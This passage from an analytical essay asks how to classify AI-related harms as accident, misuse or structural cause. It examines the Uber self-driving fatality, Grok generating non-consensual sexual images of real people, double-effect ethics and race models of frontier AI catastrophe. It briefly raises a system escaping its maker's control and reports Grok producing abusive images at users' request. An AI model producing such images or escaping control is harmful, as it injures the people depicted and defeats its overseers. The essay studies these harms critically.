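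This definition is broader than the one used in AI risk. In the slides *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, Leveson counts deliberately inflicted losses, such as security breaches, as accidents. AI researchers would call many of these misuse. Leveson also includes cases in which the technology works as designed, writing in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that software causes losses when it does what its developers intended but that behaviour is unsafe in the setting where people use it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition could exclude such a case because it requires unintended behaviour.

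In engineering, the word "accident" also implies little about an event's cause. Leveson distinguishes the events that led directly to a loss, the conditions that produced those events, and the systemic factors that allowed the conditions to exist. Production pressure is one of these systemic factors. Leveson's examples include the explosion at the Texas City refinery, where managers put short-term profits ahead of process safety and ignored warning signs. An engineer can call the explosion an accident and still blame the managers and the pressure they were under.

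A developer can also be responsible for a failure without having predicted its exact form. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) acknowledges that engineers usually cannot foresee every accident in a complex system, but argues that analyzing the system's hazards thoroughly can prevent whole classes of accidents. The managers in the test case could not defend themselves by showing that nobody had imagined this particular failure, because the 5% estimate covered serious failures in general.

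### What happened in the Uber crash

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of an apparent accident with competitive causes was a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. A Volvo SUV testing Uber's self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old pedestrian. (*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* mistakenly says that a passenger died.) An Uber employee in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but was streaming a television show on a phone.

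The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at 44 mph when its radar detected Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". With each change, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted that she was crossing. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk.

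The software did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow down gradually. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Uber had removed or limited several safeguards that might have saved her:

| Safeguard | What Uber did | Reason Uber gave |
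|---|---|---|
| Hard braking by Uber's own system | Suppressed it for one second in an emergency, and ruled it out if it could only make a crash less severe | False alarms might cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres |
| Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic brakes | Switched them off whenever Uber's system was driving | The two systems' radars could interfere, and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands |
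| A second employee in the car | Went from two operators to one in autumn 2017 | A new tablet made the work easier, and Uber could run more test cars |

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of how Herzberg might have moved. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the results are probably a little optimistic. The NTSB also calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see her and start reacting.

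Uber had good reason to expect both a pedestrian in the road and an operator looking at a phone. Operators told investigators that they routinely came across jaywalkers, and Uber used motorised dummies to train them for this. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules and dismissed nine. It had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely checked the recordings. Fortune (2018) reported that an Uber manager had sent executives a warning about safety five days before the crash.

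The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. The agency does not assign blame, and it published these findings as a "Highway Accident Report". Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, added a statement that the event "was not an accident", arguing that accidents are unforeseeable and this crash was predictable and avoidable. He concurred with the report, so his disagreement was over the word "accident". Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, accepted some fault for a death that nobody wanted, telling staff several times that "we have screwed up", according to Business Insider's *We have screwed up*.

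### Whether competition disabled the brakes

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about the crash nine months before the NTSB finished its report. In their account, the car detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned it off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive braking system would make their car look bad beside competitors'. They also felt pressure to impress the new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

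The NTSB's evidence suggests that technical failure played a larger role. The radar detected an object in good time, but Uber's software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding the crash would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. In a simulation Uber ran after the crash, a newer version of the software identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Better engineering might therefore have saved Herzberg even if the pressures inside Uber had stayed the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of the braking better fits Volvo's own system, which probably would have prevented the crash.

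The accounts also differ on motive. The NTSB report gives only the technical and operational reasons in the table for limiting the brakes, and does not mention competitors or the chief executive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe could still be right, because a company is unlikely to tell a safety investigator that its engineers were worried about their jobs, and the NTSB was not investigating whether Uber would have behaved differently without rivals.

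The evidence for a competitive motive comes from journalists, mainly a November 2018 Business Insider investigation based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. The investigation contains nearly the same phrase about dangerous trade-offs that Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote. The employees described pressure to catch up with competitors such as Waymo, Google's self-driving car business, and said leaders feared that Khosrowshahi would cancel the project. The unit planned to take him on a demonstration ride around April 2018. In November 2017, a product document set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for a big public demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard by itself. A few weeks later they restored some of the swerving, but not the hard braking.

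The timing is suspicious, but the engineers gave safety as the reason in their email, writing that sudden manoeuvres could be dangerous if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. That is consistent with what Uber later told the NTSB about false alarms. One employee observed that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother, which is true but does not show why the engineers made the change. Other insiders blamed poor communication between teams. The claim that the unit as a whole was under competitive pressure is therefore well supported, but it is plausible, not proven, that this pressure caused the engineers to disable the brakes.

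Uber's decision to use one operator per car is better evidence that it put speed ahead of safety, although Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not mention it. Uber told the NTSB that the change let it put more test cars on the road. According to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*, it doubled the distance the same two drivers could cover, at a time when the industry treated miles driven as a measure of progress. Uber later admitted that some of its measures had created "perverse incentives". It had switched to one operator despite some employees' safety concerns, according to a New York Times report that Fortune (2018) summarised.

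Uber's changes after the crash also suggest that it had given up safety to save time. It moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's braking commands would take priority, so that Volvo's automatic braking could stay on. It also put a second operator back in each car and stopped suppressing emergency braking. Uber reported no increase in false alarms at its new top speed of 25 mph. Testing on public roads resumed in December 2018, nine months after Herzberg's death. Uber could presumably have made most of these changes before the crash if it had been willing to test more slowly.

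### Classifying the failure and the release separately

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* describes the Uber crash as an accident. A commenter objected that engineers had chosen looking good over safety, and one of the post's authors accepted that "accident" was only part of the description. The commenter was probably too confident about the motive, but was right that people at Uber had made a choice, which the word "accident" tends to hide.

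An investigator can avoid this by classifying the system's failure separately from the decision to release it. The failure is an accident if nobody wanted or planned the harm. To classify the decision, the investigator has to ask what the people who approved the release knew, what else they could have done, and why they went ahead. "Accident" fairly describes the whole event only if they had tested competently and had no good reason to expect the danger.

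At Uber, the software's repeated misclassification of Herzberg was an accident. But Uber decided to switch off Volvo's automatic braking, remove the second operator, and design the software to suppress hard braking for a second, which it did. In the test case, investigators might find that the system failed by accident after managers knowingly released it, with an estimated 5% risk of serious failure, to get ahead of a rival. Engineers can then investigate the failure while a regulator or court deals with the managers, without either waiting for the other.

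The rule becomes less reliable as the known risk approaches certainty, because calling a nearly certain failure an accident would mislead nearly everyone, even if the managers sincerely regretted it. When the known risk is 5%, it is still reasonable to call the failure an accident, provided that the finding also describes the decision to release the system.

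## Testing whether it was misuse

Zwetsloot and Dafoe define misuse as any unethical use of AI, while Clarke and Whittlestone limit it to malicious use. The managers in the test case wished nobody harm, so their decision could be misuse only under the broader definition. It meets that definition if quintupling the public's risk for a commercial lead was unethical and if releasing a system counts as using it.

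Seb Farquhar, commenting on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, suggested that negligent but unintended harm sits between accident and misuse. The test case seems at first to belong there too, although its managers were reckless, not merely negligent.

### Whether releasing a system is using it

In ordinary speech, a company that releases a product is not the one using it, just as a car dealer does not drive the cars it sells. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples of misuse all involve people who operate the technology, and under the access restrictions they discuss, the developer would help prevent such misuse.

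But many AI developers keep much more control than a car dealer does. They run the system on their own computers, where it produces every answer users receive, and they can change it or switch it off at any time. Such a company is, in a fairly ordinary sense, using the system to make money. A developer that instead publishes its model for download no longer operates the copies that cause harm. It would be odd if this technical difference decided whether the managers in the test case were misusers, since they would have known the same thing and taken the same risk either way.

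A better objection is that in typical misuse the system does what somebody wants. Evan Murphy, another commenter, reserved the word "misuse" for cases in which AI obeys operators with bad aims. In the test case, nobody wants the failure that causes the harm. Rob Bensinger considered a more extreme example, in which someone tries to become a dictator using AI but cannot control it. Bensinger called even that an accident, because a person's aims hardly matter once the system does not carry them out. This is a good reason not to call the failure misuse, but the decision to release the system could still be an unethical use of it.

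A developer can be a misuser in the narrow sense. A company that built a chatbot to defraud its own customers would be one, and if it sold the chatbot to other fraudsters, both the company and the buyers would be misusing AI. In the test case, however, the harm would serve none of the managers' aims.

### Whether foreseen harm is intended harm

A critic could reply that managers who foresee harm and go ahead have, in effect, intended it, because people choose an action together with the consequences they know it will have. A manager who knows that a release will injure people has accepted those injuries to get something else, and the manager's regret does not help the victims. Some philosophers deny that the difference between intended and merely foreseen consequences ever matters morally. If they are right, the narrow definition of misuse should not depend on that difference.

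The best-known defence of the distinction is the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. It holds that people pursuing a good end may sometimes cause serious harm as a side effect, but may not cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the example of two bomber pilots. One kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. The other attacks a military target, knowing that the bombs will kill just as many civilians nearby. Most people who accept the doctrine think only the second pilot may go ahead.

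Joseph Mangan, writing in 1949, set four conditions for causing harm in this way:

- The action is good in itself, or at least neutral.
- The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
- There is a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect.

The encyclopedia argues that any plausible version also requires people to minimise the harm and look for less harmful alternatives. The philosopher Michael Walzer adds that they must be willing to take on extra risk themselves or give up some of the benefit to do so.

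Suppose the safety team in the test case had put the chance of serious failure at 99%. The managers could still meet Mangan's first three conditions, since selling software is not wrong in itself, they want to win customers and not to injure anyone, and the injuries would not help them win customers. But they would fail the fourth, because beating a rival to market is not a grave enough reason to cause a nearly certain disaster, and they could have done less harm by waiting. The doctrine therefore supports their claim that they did not intend the harm, but the release is still wrong under it, because not intending harm satisfies only one of the four conditions.

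Daily Philosophy's *The Principle of Double Effect* says that a few deaths may be acceptable in a vaccination campaign that saves thousands of people, but not if they happen because someone wanted to save money on testing. It adds that the doctrine doesn't excuse a person who picks the more dangerous of two vaccines. The developer in the test case has a similar choice between the system it has now and a safer version in six months.

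Calling the release misuse is at least defensible when harm is practically certain. Lawyers' standard example of oblique intent is a man who blows up an aircraft for the insurance money. He doesn't wish to harm the crew, but most people would say he misused explosives.

The argument is much weaker at 5%. Even if foreseen harm counts as intended, the managers foresaw only a risk of failure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates intending to impose a risk of death from intending to cause death. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient intends to expose the patient to the dangers of surgery in order to lower the patient's overall risk. The managers also knowingly imposed a risk, but it benefited the company and not the people exposed to it. That may make them reckless, but it does not show that they intended anyone to be hurt.

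A low probability of harm also makes it easier to find a proportionate reason for the release, though profit would still be a weak one. Peter Cataldo, who writes on the Catholic moral tradition, lists the certainty of the bad effect among the things to weigh.

Philosophers also dispute whether anyone can apply the distinction neutrally. Joshua Knobe's research found that people are more likely to say someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. For example, a person might say that a bystander who diverts a runaway trolley to save five people does not intend to kill the one worker on the other track, but that a bystander who diverts it to save a rare wildflower does. An official who is already angry about a release may similarly read intent into it. The official would do better to record what the managers expected, and how likely they thought it was, before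 using the word "intended".

Other critics, including T. M. Scanlon, hold that intentions do not determine whether an action is permissible, though they can reveal flaws in someone's reasoning. On that view, an official could condemn the release without establishing what the managers intended.

### Grok and the people who abused it

The test case has no outside wrongdoer, but a developer may release a system that works as designed, knowing that other people will abuse it. The best-documented recent example is Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. SpaceX, another Musk company, has since bought xAI and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence.

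In December 2025, xAI let everyone with an X account edit photographs with Grok. Users began asking it to undress people, mostly women, in pictures that those people or others had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Computer Weekly reported at the time that people regarded this as misuse of the chatbot. Many of the users were indeed misusing Grok under either definition.

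The company had received warnings well before this. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reported that X's safety teams had repeatedly told management that its AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Someone who worked on the image generator had often seen requests to undress people since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. In June, a post on X drawing attention to such requests got more than 27 million views. xAI's own safety team had two or three people for most of that year, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens.

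Much of this comes from anonymous former employees, and neither company responded to the Post's detailed questions. But outsiders had also warned publicly. In August 2025, fifteen groups called for an investigation of Grok Imagine, xAI's new image and video tool, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026). These warnings described both the abuse and its likely victims, which made them far more specific than the testers' feeling that GPT-4o was "slightly off".

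If the reports are accurate, managers who had read the warnings could have been practically certain in December that some users would make such images, because users already were. They may not have foreseen millions of images, but by early January they could no longer have doubted the scale, so the decision to keep the tools running is easier to judge than the decision to launch them.

X first blamed users. Its safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The company then limited image generation on X to paying customers. Musk said that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes produce something unexpected, and that the company would fix any such bug immediately. This explanation suggests both misuse and an accident, but it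 does not cover users who type plain requests into a tool that usually grants them.

On 14 January, X announced that it would stop users from making images of real people in revealing clothes where they were illegal. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted reports that the change did not cover one version of Grok on X, and that the next morning people in Britain, France and Belgium could still make images of real people in swimwear. The Post found that Americans could still do so in the separate Grok app. In June, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes still available on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

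### What regulators could reach

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission followed two weeks later. Ofcom asked whether X had done enough to assess the risk of these images spreading on its platform and to take them down. It could not investigate how the standalone Grok service created illegal images, because the UK's Online Safety Act generally covers chatbot-made images only if they are pornographic, users can share them with one another, or the chatbot searched the internet to make them. Britain's data protection regulator, which has different powers, began a wider inquiry in February into how both companies developed and deployed Grok.

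European law requires X to look for such risks in advance. But according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a low risk. The Commission had still not announced an outcome in early December, when a separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

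In the United States, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI in January. Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* reports that they acknowledged that "bad actors" among users played a part, but also accused xAI of deliberately designing Grok to produce explicit content. Virginia and Oregon sued in November under their consumer protection laws. The company told reporters that it has no tolerance for such material and that people who try to create it should be prosecuted. It has sued at least three users. Stanciuc's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026) points out that the company was by then also defending itself against suits that put the responsibility on xAI.

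Both sides could be right, since a user's guilt does not reduce what the developer knew.

### Competition and intent at xAI

There is some evidence that competition influenced xAI. The Post's sources said Musk pressed staff to make Grok more popular and championed a measure of how many seconds people spent talking to it. Grok ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's app store, which bothered Musk. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to promote a "lagging product". But AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) notes that both states' suits draw heavily on press investigations, so they are not independent confirmation of what the press reported.

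The evidence also does not show that competition drove the release. None of these accounts suggests that xAI chose its December date to beat a rival's launch. Musk had promoted Grok from the start as an edgier alternative to "woke" chatbots, and might have wanted loose limits on sexual content even without competitors. The largest AI companies generally kept strict limits on editing pictures of real people, so xAI was not matching a rival's lower standards, though it may have been trying to win users by setting its own standards lower. The episode is therefore good evidence about how to treat a developer whose customers do the harm, but weaker evidence about developers who would have waited if they had no rivals.

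The Grok case also raises a harder question about intent than the test case does. The developer in the test case would gain nothing from a malfunction, whereas sexual images may have helped xAI. Grok's average daily downloads from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than on the same days in December, according to figures in the Post. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) describes the states' allegation that executives allowed such images in order to gain market share. If the states prove this, the images were a means to the company's end rather than a side effect, so the doctrine of double effect would not excuse allowing them.

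The company's best answer is probably that it wanted to allow sexual images of imaginary adults, which Musk has defended, and never wanted images of real people without their consent. But some harms are so close to what a person is trying to do that it is hard to believe the person did not intend them, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of closeness. Warren Quinn proposed asking instead whether someone deliberately involved the victims to further a purpose, even if the harm itself was of no use. By that test, much would depend on whether xAI wanted people to edit strangers' photographs because doing so brought in traffic.

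The complaint in *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), filed in March, points out that Musk joined the bikini trend on 31 December. He posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and one of a rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. This suggests that he found the trend funny and was happy to publicise it, but it does not prove that he wanted users to undress people without their consent.

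### The cost of calling the developer a misuser

Calling a reckless developer a misuser makes people look for malicious intent. If the managers in the test case can show that they hoped nothing would go wrong, they will seem to have answered the charge, even though their hopes did nothing to reduce the risk. The broad definition avoids this problem in principle, but few readers of an official finding of "misuse" will know which definition it uses.

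Calling this misuse also draws attention to who has access to the system. X's warnings to users and xAI's lawsuits may deter some people, but everyone else still has the same tool. Charging for image generation restricted access, but in Virginia's view it merely made the abuse profitable. Others have tried to change the product itself. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, has asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards in Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, called the users' behaviour "all too predictable" and said that companies should deal with such behaviour before they release a product (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General).

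Access controls would be even less useful in the test case, where the system could fail even though every user behaved well. It also makes little sense to keep a developer away from a system it has built. A large fine might change the company's incentives, but a regulator can fine a developer for recklessness without calling its conduct misuse.

"Reckless release" is therefore the more accurate finding for the test case, provided the race did not justify the risk. When outsiders also abuse the system, as they did with Grok, an investigator can call their conduct misuse and judge the developer separately, based on what it knew at release and what it did once the abuse began.

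## Testing whether the cause was structural

The managers in the test case may accept everything in the safety team's report and still say that the industry left them no choice. A rival was going to release a competing system in three months whatever they did. If the public would have faced much the same danger anyway, the cause was structural, and punishing one developer would change little.

The single-actor test for this claim is whether the risk would have stayed about the same if this one developer had behaved differently. The test comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective, but they did not say how to apply the idea to a single decision or how small a change in risk can be ignored.

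### Applying the single-actor test

The answer depends partly on how dangerous the rival's system is, which the test case leaves open. The table shows the chance that at least one of the two systems fails seriously, assuming they fail independently.

| Risk from the rival's system | Developer releases now | Developer waits six months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.8% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 20.8% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 50.5% |

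Waiting helps in every row, so the risk would not have stayed the same. It helps less when the rival is very dangerous, but the difference between 52.5% and 50.5% is still a two-point chance of a serious failure, even if someone might call the two figures "about the same". An official who would worry about a 2% risk on its own should not ignore it because a competitor has created a larger one.

This arithmetic assumes that a second dangerous system adds to the danger, but sometimes it only replaces the first. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful medical advice, and every customer its developer loses goes to an equally faulty rival. The same number of people get bad advice whichever company serves them, so the test points to a structural cause. Waiting would still have spared the public three months of exposure, since the rival's product was not yet out. A system that might escape its maker's control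 is different, because one escape is enough to cause the harm and a second system adds another chance of escape. An investigator therefore has to know which kind of failure the safety team feared before applying the test.

The test should also account for how the rival would have reacted. An early release may lead the rival to cut its own testing, which would make the developer's decision more harmful than it appears in the table. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment tended to copy a competitor's unsafe move, although that is weak evidence of what companies would do.

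A developer may also still be to blame for a harm that, by the single-actor test, it could not have prevented. Suppose two factories each release enough poison into a river to kill all the fish. By the test, neither owner could have prevented the deaths, because the other factory's poison would have killed the fish anyway, but between them they killed every fish.

### Why developers who dislike risk take it

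*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), presents one of the best-known mathematical models of why competitors might create a danger that none of them wants. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much of its capability to give up for the sake of safety. The team with the most capability left wins, and the less safety it chose, the more likely a disaster for everyone. A team likes winning best but also gets something from a rival's safe victory, unless "enmity" between the teams is at its maximum. More enmity makes the teams less careful, and adding teams can also increase the danger. More surprisingly, information about rivals can increase it too, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind also knows that too much caution could lose the race. The managers in the test case are in roughly this position.

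Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, goes further in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) by calculating how much one developer's restraint would achieve. The paper describes a future "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The numbers that follow illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts.

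The model represents danger as hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if one has not occurred already. The sum of the hazard over the whole period is the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−H</sup>. When H is small, the probability is nearly equal to H, so an H of 0.01 means a chance of about 1%, but an H of 1.39 means a chance of 75%.

Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Spending more gets it to the end of the period sooner, but leaves less time for safety research to accumulate. A catastrophe caused by any developer's system destroys the value of every developer's business. The model then comes down to whether a developer would accept one more month of delay, which depends on five quantities:

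- V is the value of a month: how much cumulative hazard falls if every developer takes a month longer.
- r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%, which is what a developer loses by receiving its profits a month later.
- N is the number of developers, here three.
- κ (kappa) measures how much a head start helps in winning the market. Gan sets it at 0.075 a month, so a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5.
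- π (pi, used here only as a label) is the share of the industry's total value that goes to the winner as a prize. Gan sets it at one half. The developers divide the rest equally, whoever wins.

Suppose first that a common rule delays all three developers by a month. Nobody falls behind, so the only cost is the 0.25% lost by earning profits later. The developers should accept the delay in their joint interest whenever it cuts cumulative hazard by at least 0.25%, which is when V is at least r.

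A developer that waits alone gets less benefit and pays a higher price. Its system accounts for only a third of the industry's hazard, so its delay reduces the total by a third of V. It still loses 0.25% to discounting, and it also falls behind. When the three are level, each has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize. A month's delay lowers that chance by about 1.7 percentage points, or a twentieth. Since the prize makes up half of what the developer expects to be worth, it loses about 2.5% of its expected value. In symbols, that loss is κ(N−1)π/N. The developer therefore accepts the delay only if

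V/N ≥ r + κ(N−1)π/N.

Multiplying both sides by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π.

With Gan's numbers, the right-hand side is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3%. A month of delay must therefore reduce the danger 33 times as much to persuade one racing developer to wait as to persuade all three to wait together. If the prize stays the same size, the threshold is 5.0% with two developers and 10.6% with four.

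The test case roughly fits this scale. Six months of safety work would lower the hazard from the developer's own system by about 0.7% for each month of delay. By Gan's figures, a developer with one rival would lose about 2.5% of its expected value for each month it waited alone, so it would release. If both companies had to wait, each would lose only 0.25% a month, and both would willingly wait. This assumes that a serious failure would ruin both companies. If it would mostly hurt other people, the developer would have even less reason to wait. Either way, the managers acted as one would expect given their incentives.

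### How much of the danger comes from competition

Two forces separate the racing developers from the common rule. One is the contest for the prize, which rewards whoever arrives early. The other is what Gan calls the hazard externality: each developer counts only its own share of the danger it creates and ignores the losses it imposes on its rivals. Gan removes each force in turn:

| Forces at work | Cut in hazard needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on research | Chance of catastrophe |
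|---|---|---|---|
| Both (racing) | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Racing developers get through the takeoff period in 18 months. They would take 55 months without the race and 69 months under a common rule. The common rule in the last row is extremely strict, since it stops nearly all capability research and leaves growth in computing power as the main source of progress. A common rule that could delay arrival by at most a year would leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

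Racing thus raises the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 6% to 75%. The contest's share of that increase depends on whether one removes it before or after the hazard externality, and either order is equally valid. Removing the contest first lowers the chance from 75% to 12%, which is 63 of the 69 points, or about 91%. Removing the externality first lowers the chance to 33%, and removing the contest then lowers it to 6%, so the contest accounts for only 27 points, or about 39%.

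Both calculations are correct. The two forces multiply each other, because a developer that counts only a third of the danger needs three times as large a cut in hazard to make up for a given loss to its rivals. Much of the danger exists only when both forces are present, so that part can't be assigned to one or the other. Similarly, if a fire needed both petrol and a match, nobody could say what percentage of it was due to the match. Gan also reports the average over the two orders, 65%, but averaging is a convention for dividing the overlap evenly.

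Clarke and Whittlestone's question of how much incentives contribute to a given risk may therefore have no single answer. If "structural" means everything a common rule would remove, all 69 points from racing qualify. If it means only the part due to rivalry over the market, the answer is 91% or 39%, depending on the order. An official who reports a percentage should first say what change it compares with, but reporting the change itself would usually be clearer, for example "a rule binding all three developers would cut the risk from 75% to 6%."

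All these figures depend heavily on the inputs. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on research and chose κ to match, so the contest's large role partly follows from that assumption. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25% instead, a common rule would lower it to about 4%, and the contest's share of the gap would be 69% or 20%. If the chance at full speed were below about 12%, no value of κ would fit the assumed behaviour.

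The model also leaves out revenue from customers during the race and any harm to people outside the industry. The common rule therefore suits the developers' shareholders, and the public might well want a stricter one. Delay reduces danger in the model only because safety research accumulates in the meantime. Without that research, waiting would prolong exposure to dangerous systems, so racing developers would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to. The test case meets this condition, because the safety team expected six more months of work to remove four fifths of the risk.

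### When one developer slows down alone

Gan also calculates what happens if one of the three developers restrains itself and the other two respond as they like, which is a numerical version of the single-actor test. All three start at 50% research and a 75% chance of catastrophe.

| Restrained developer's research | Rivals' research | Chance of catastrophe if it acts alone | Chance if all three adopt the same limit | Share of the common rule's benefit it achieves alone |
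|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Gan emphasises the last column, which shows that one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. That is a good argument for a common rule, but the single-actor test is whether the risk would have stayed about the same if one developer had held back. In this scenario it would not, because one developer acting alone could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57%, a reduction few safety measures would match.

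Most of that reduction does not depend on the rivals' cooperation. If they had carried on at 50%, Gan's formula would still give a chance of about 61%, because the restrained developer's own system would have become much safer. This assumes that each developer's system accounts for a third of the danger. A small company far behind the leaders would reduce the danger less by slowing down, and one well ahead of everyone else might reduce it more.

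The rivals' response is less certain. In the table, they slow down because a weaker competitor improves their chances of winning the prize, which gives them more to lose in a catastrophe. If the prize were smaller compared with what each developer keeps anyway, a little restraint by one would make the others speed up. Gan's baseline is exactly on the boundary between these two cases, so a very small cut in one developer's speed would not affect its rivals' speed.

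Restraint also lowers a developer's own expected value. By Gan's payoff formula, the developer in the first row would be worth about a fifth less, on average, than if it had kept racing, even after allowing for the lower chance of catastrophe. A voluntary pledge by all three would be unstable because each would gain by breaking it. But the model does not support a claim that a delay would have ruined the company, since it would have kept about four-fifths of its expected value.

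### "If we do not, someone else will"

Even if competition made a release likely, the developer may still have been wrong to go ahead. Managers often justify a release by saying that if they had not released the system, someone else would have. Philosophers call this the replaceability argument. It assumes that a rival would have caused the same harm and that an action is not wrong if it leaves nobody worse off.

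The first claim is often false for companies even when it is true for their staff. If an engineer resigns in protest, the developer may hire someone just as capable within weeks. In the test case, however, the rival will release its system whether or not the developer does, so an early release gives the public two dangerous systems instead of one. The managers would also need to know that the rival's system was at least as dangerous as theirs, and they are unlikely to have seen the estimate from the rival's safety team.

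"It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", a 1975 paper by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, addresses the second claim. Glover imagines a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. Each bandit steals one villager's bowl, and every villager goes hungry. The bandits then have moral doubts, so the next time each of them takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover answers that people who each contribute a small part of a harm are responsible for that part, even if it is too small to perceive.

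This works well against a developer that says its release added too little to the overall danger to matter. If ten companies each shorten their testing slightly because the other nine have, each can point out that its own contribution was minor, but the public still ends up with ten undertested systems.

It works less well against someone who is replaceable, because the bandits' thefts add up, while a perfect substitute adds no harm. A hired killer might accept a contract knowing that another killer would otherwise have taken it. The victim is no worse off than they would have been, but hardly anyone would think the killing was permissible, and most people would object simply that the man killed somebody. A strict consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, has to look for other effects to object to. These are not hard to find in an AI race. An early release gives competitors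 a reason to hurry, and a refusal gives cautious employees at other companies an example to cite when they ask for more time.

The rival can also make the replaceability argument. If each company is excused on the grounds that the other would have gone ahead, nobody is responsible for a danger that both chose to create. Sometimes the prediction is self-fulfilling, as when firms in Choi and colleagues' model rush only because each expects the other to.

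Pressure can still count in a developer's favour when an official decides how severely to treat the developer. People generally blame someone less for giving in to a threat than for acting from greed, and less still if that person would have lost a great deal by resisting. But the threat usually has to be extreme before it excuses the act completely. The Model Penal Code's defence of duress, for example, requires a threat of unlawful force against a person, so losing customers to a competitor would not qualify.

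### Whether racing is in the racer's interest

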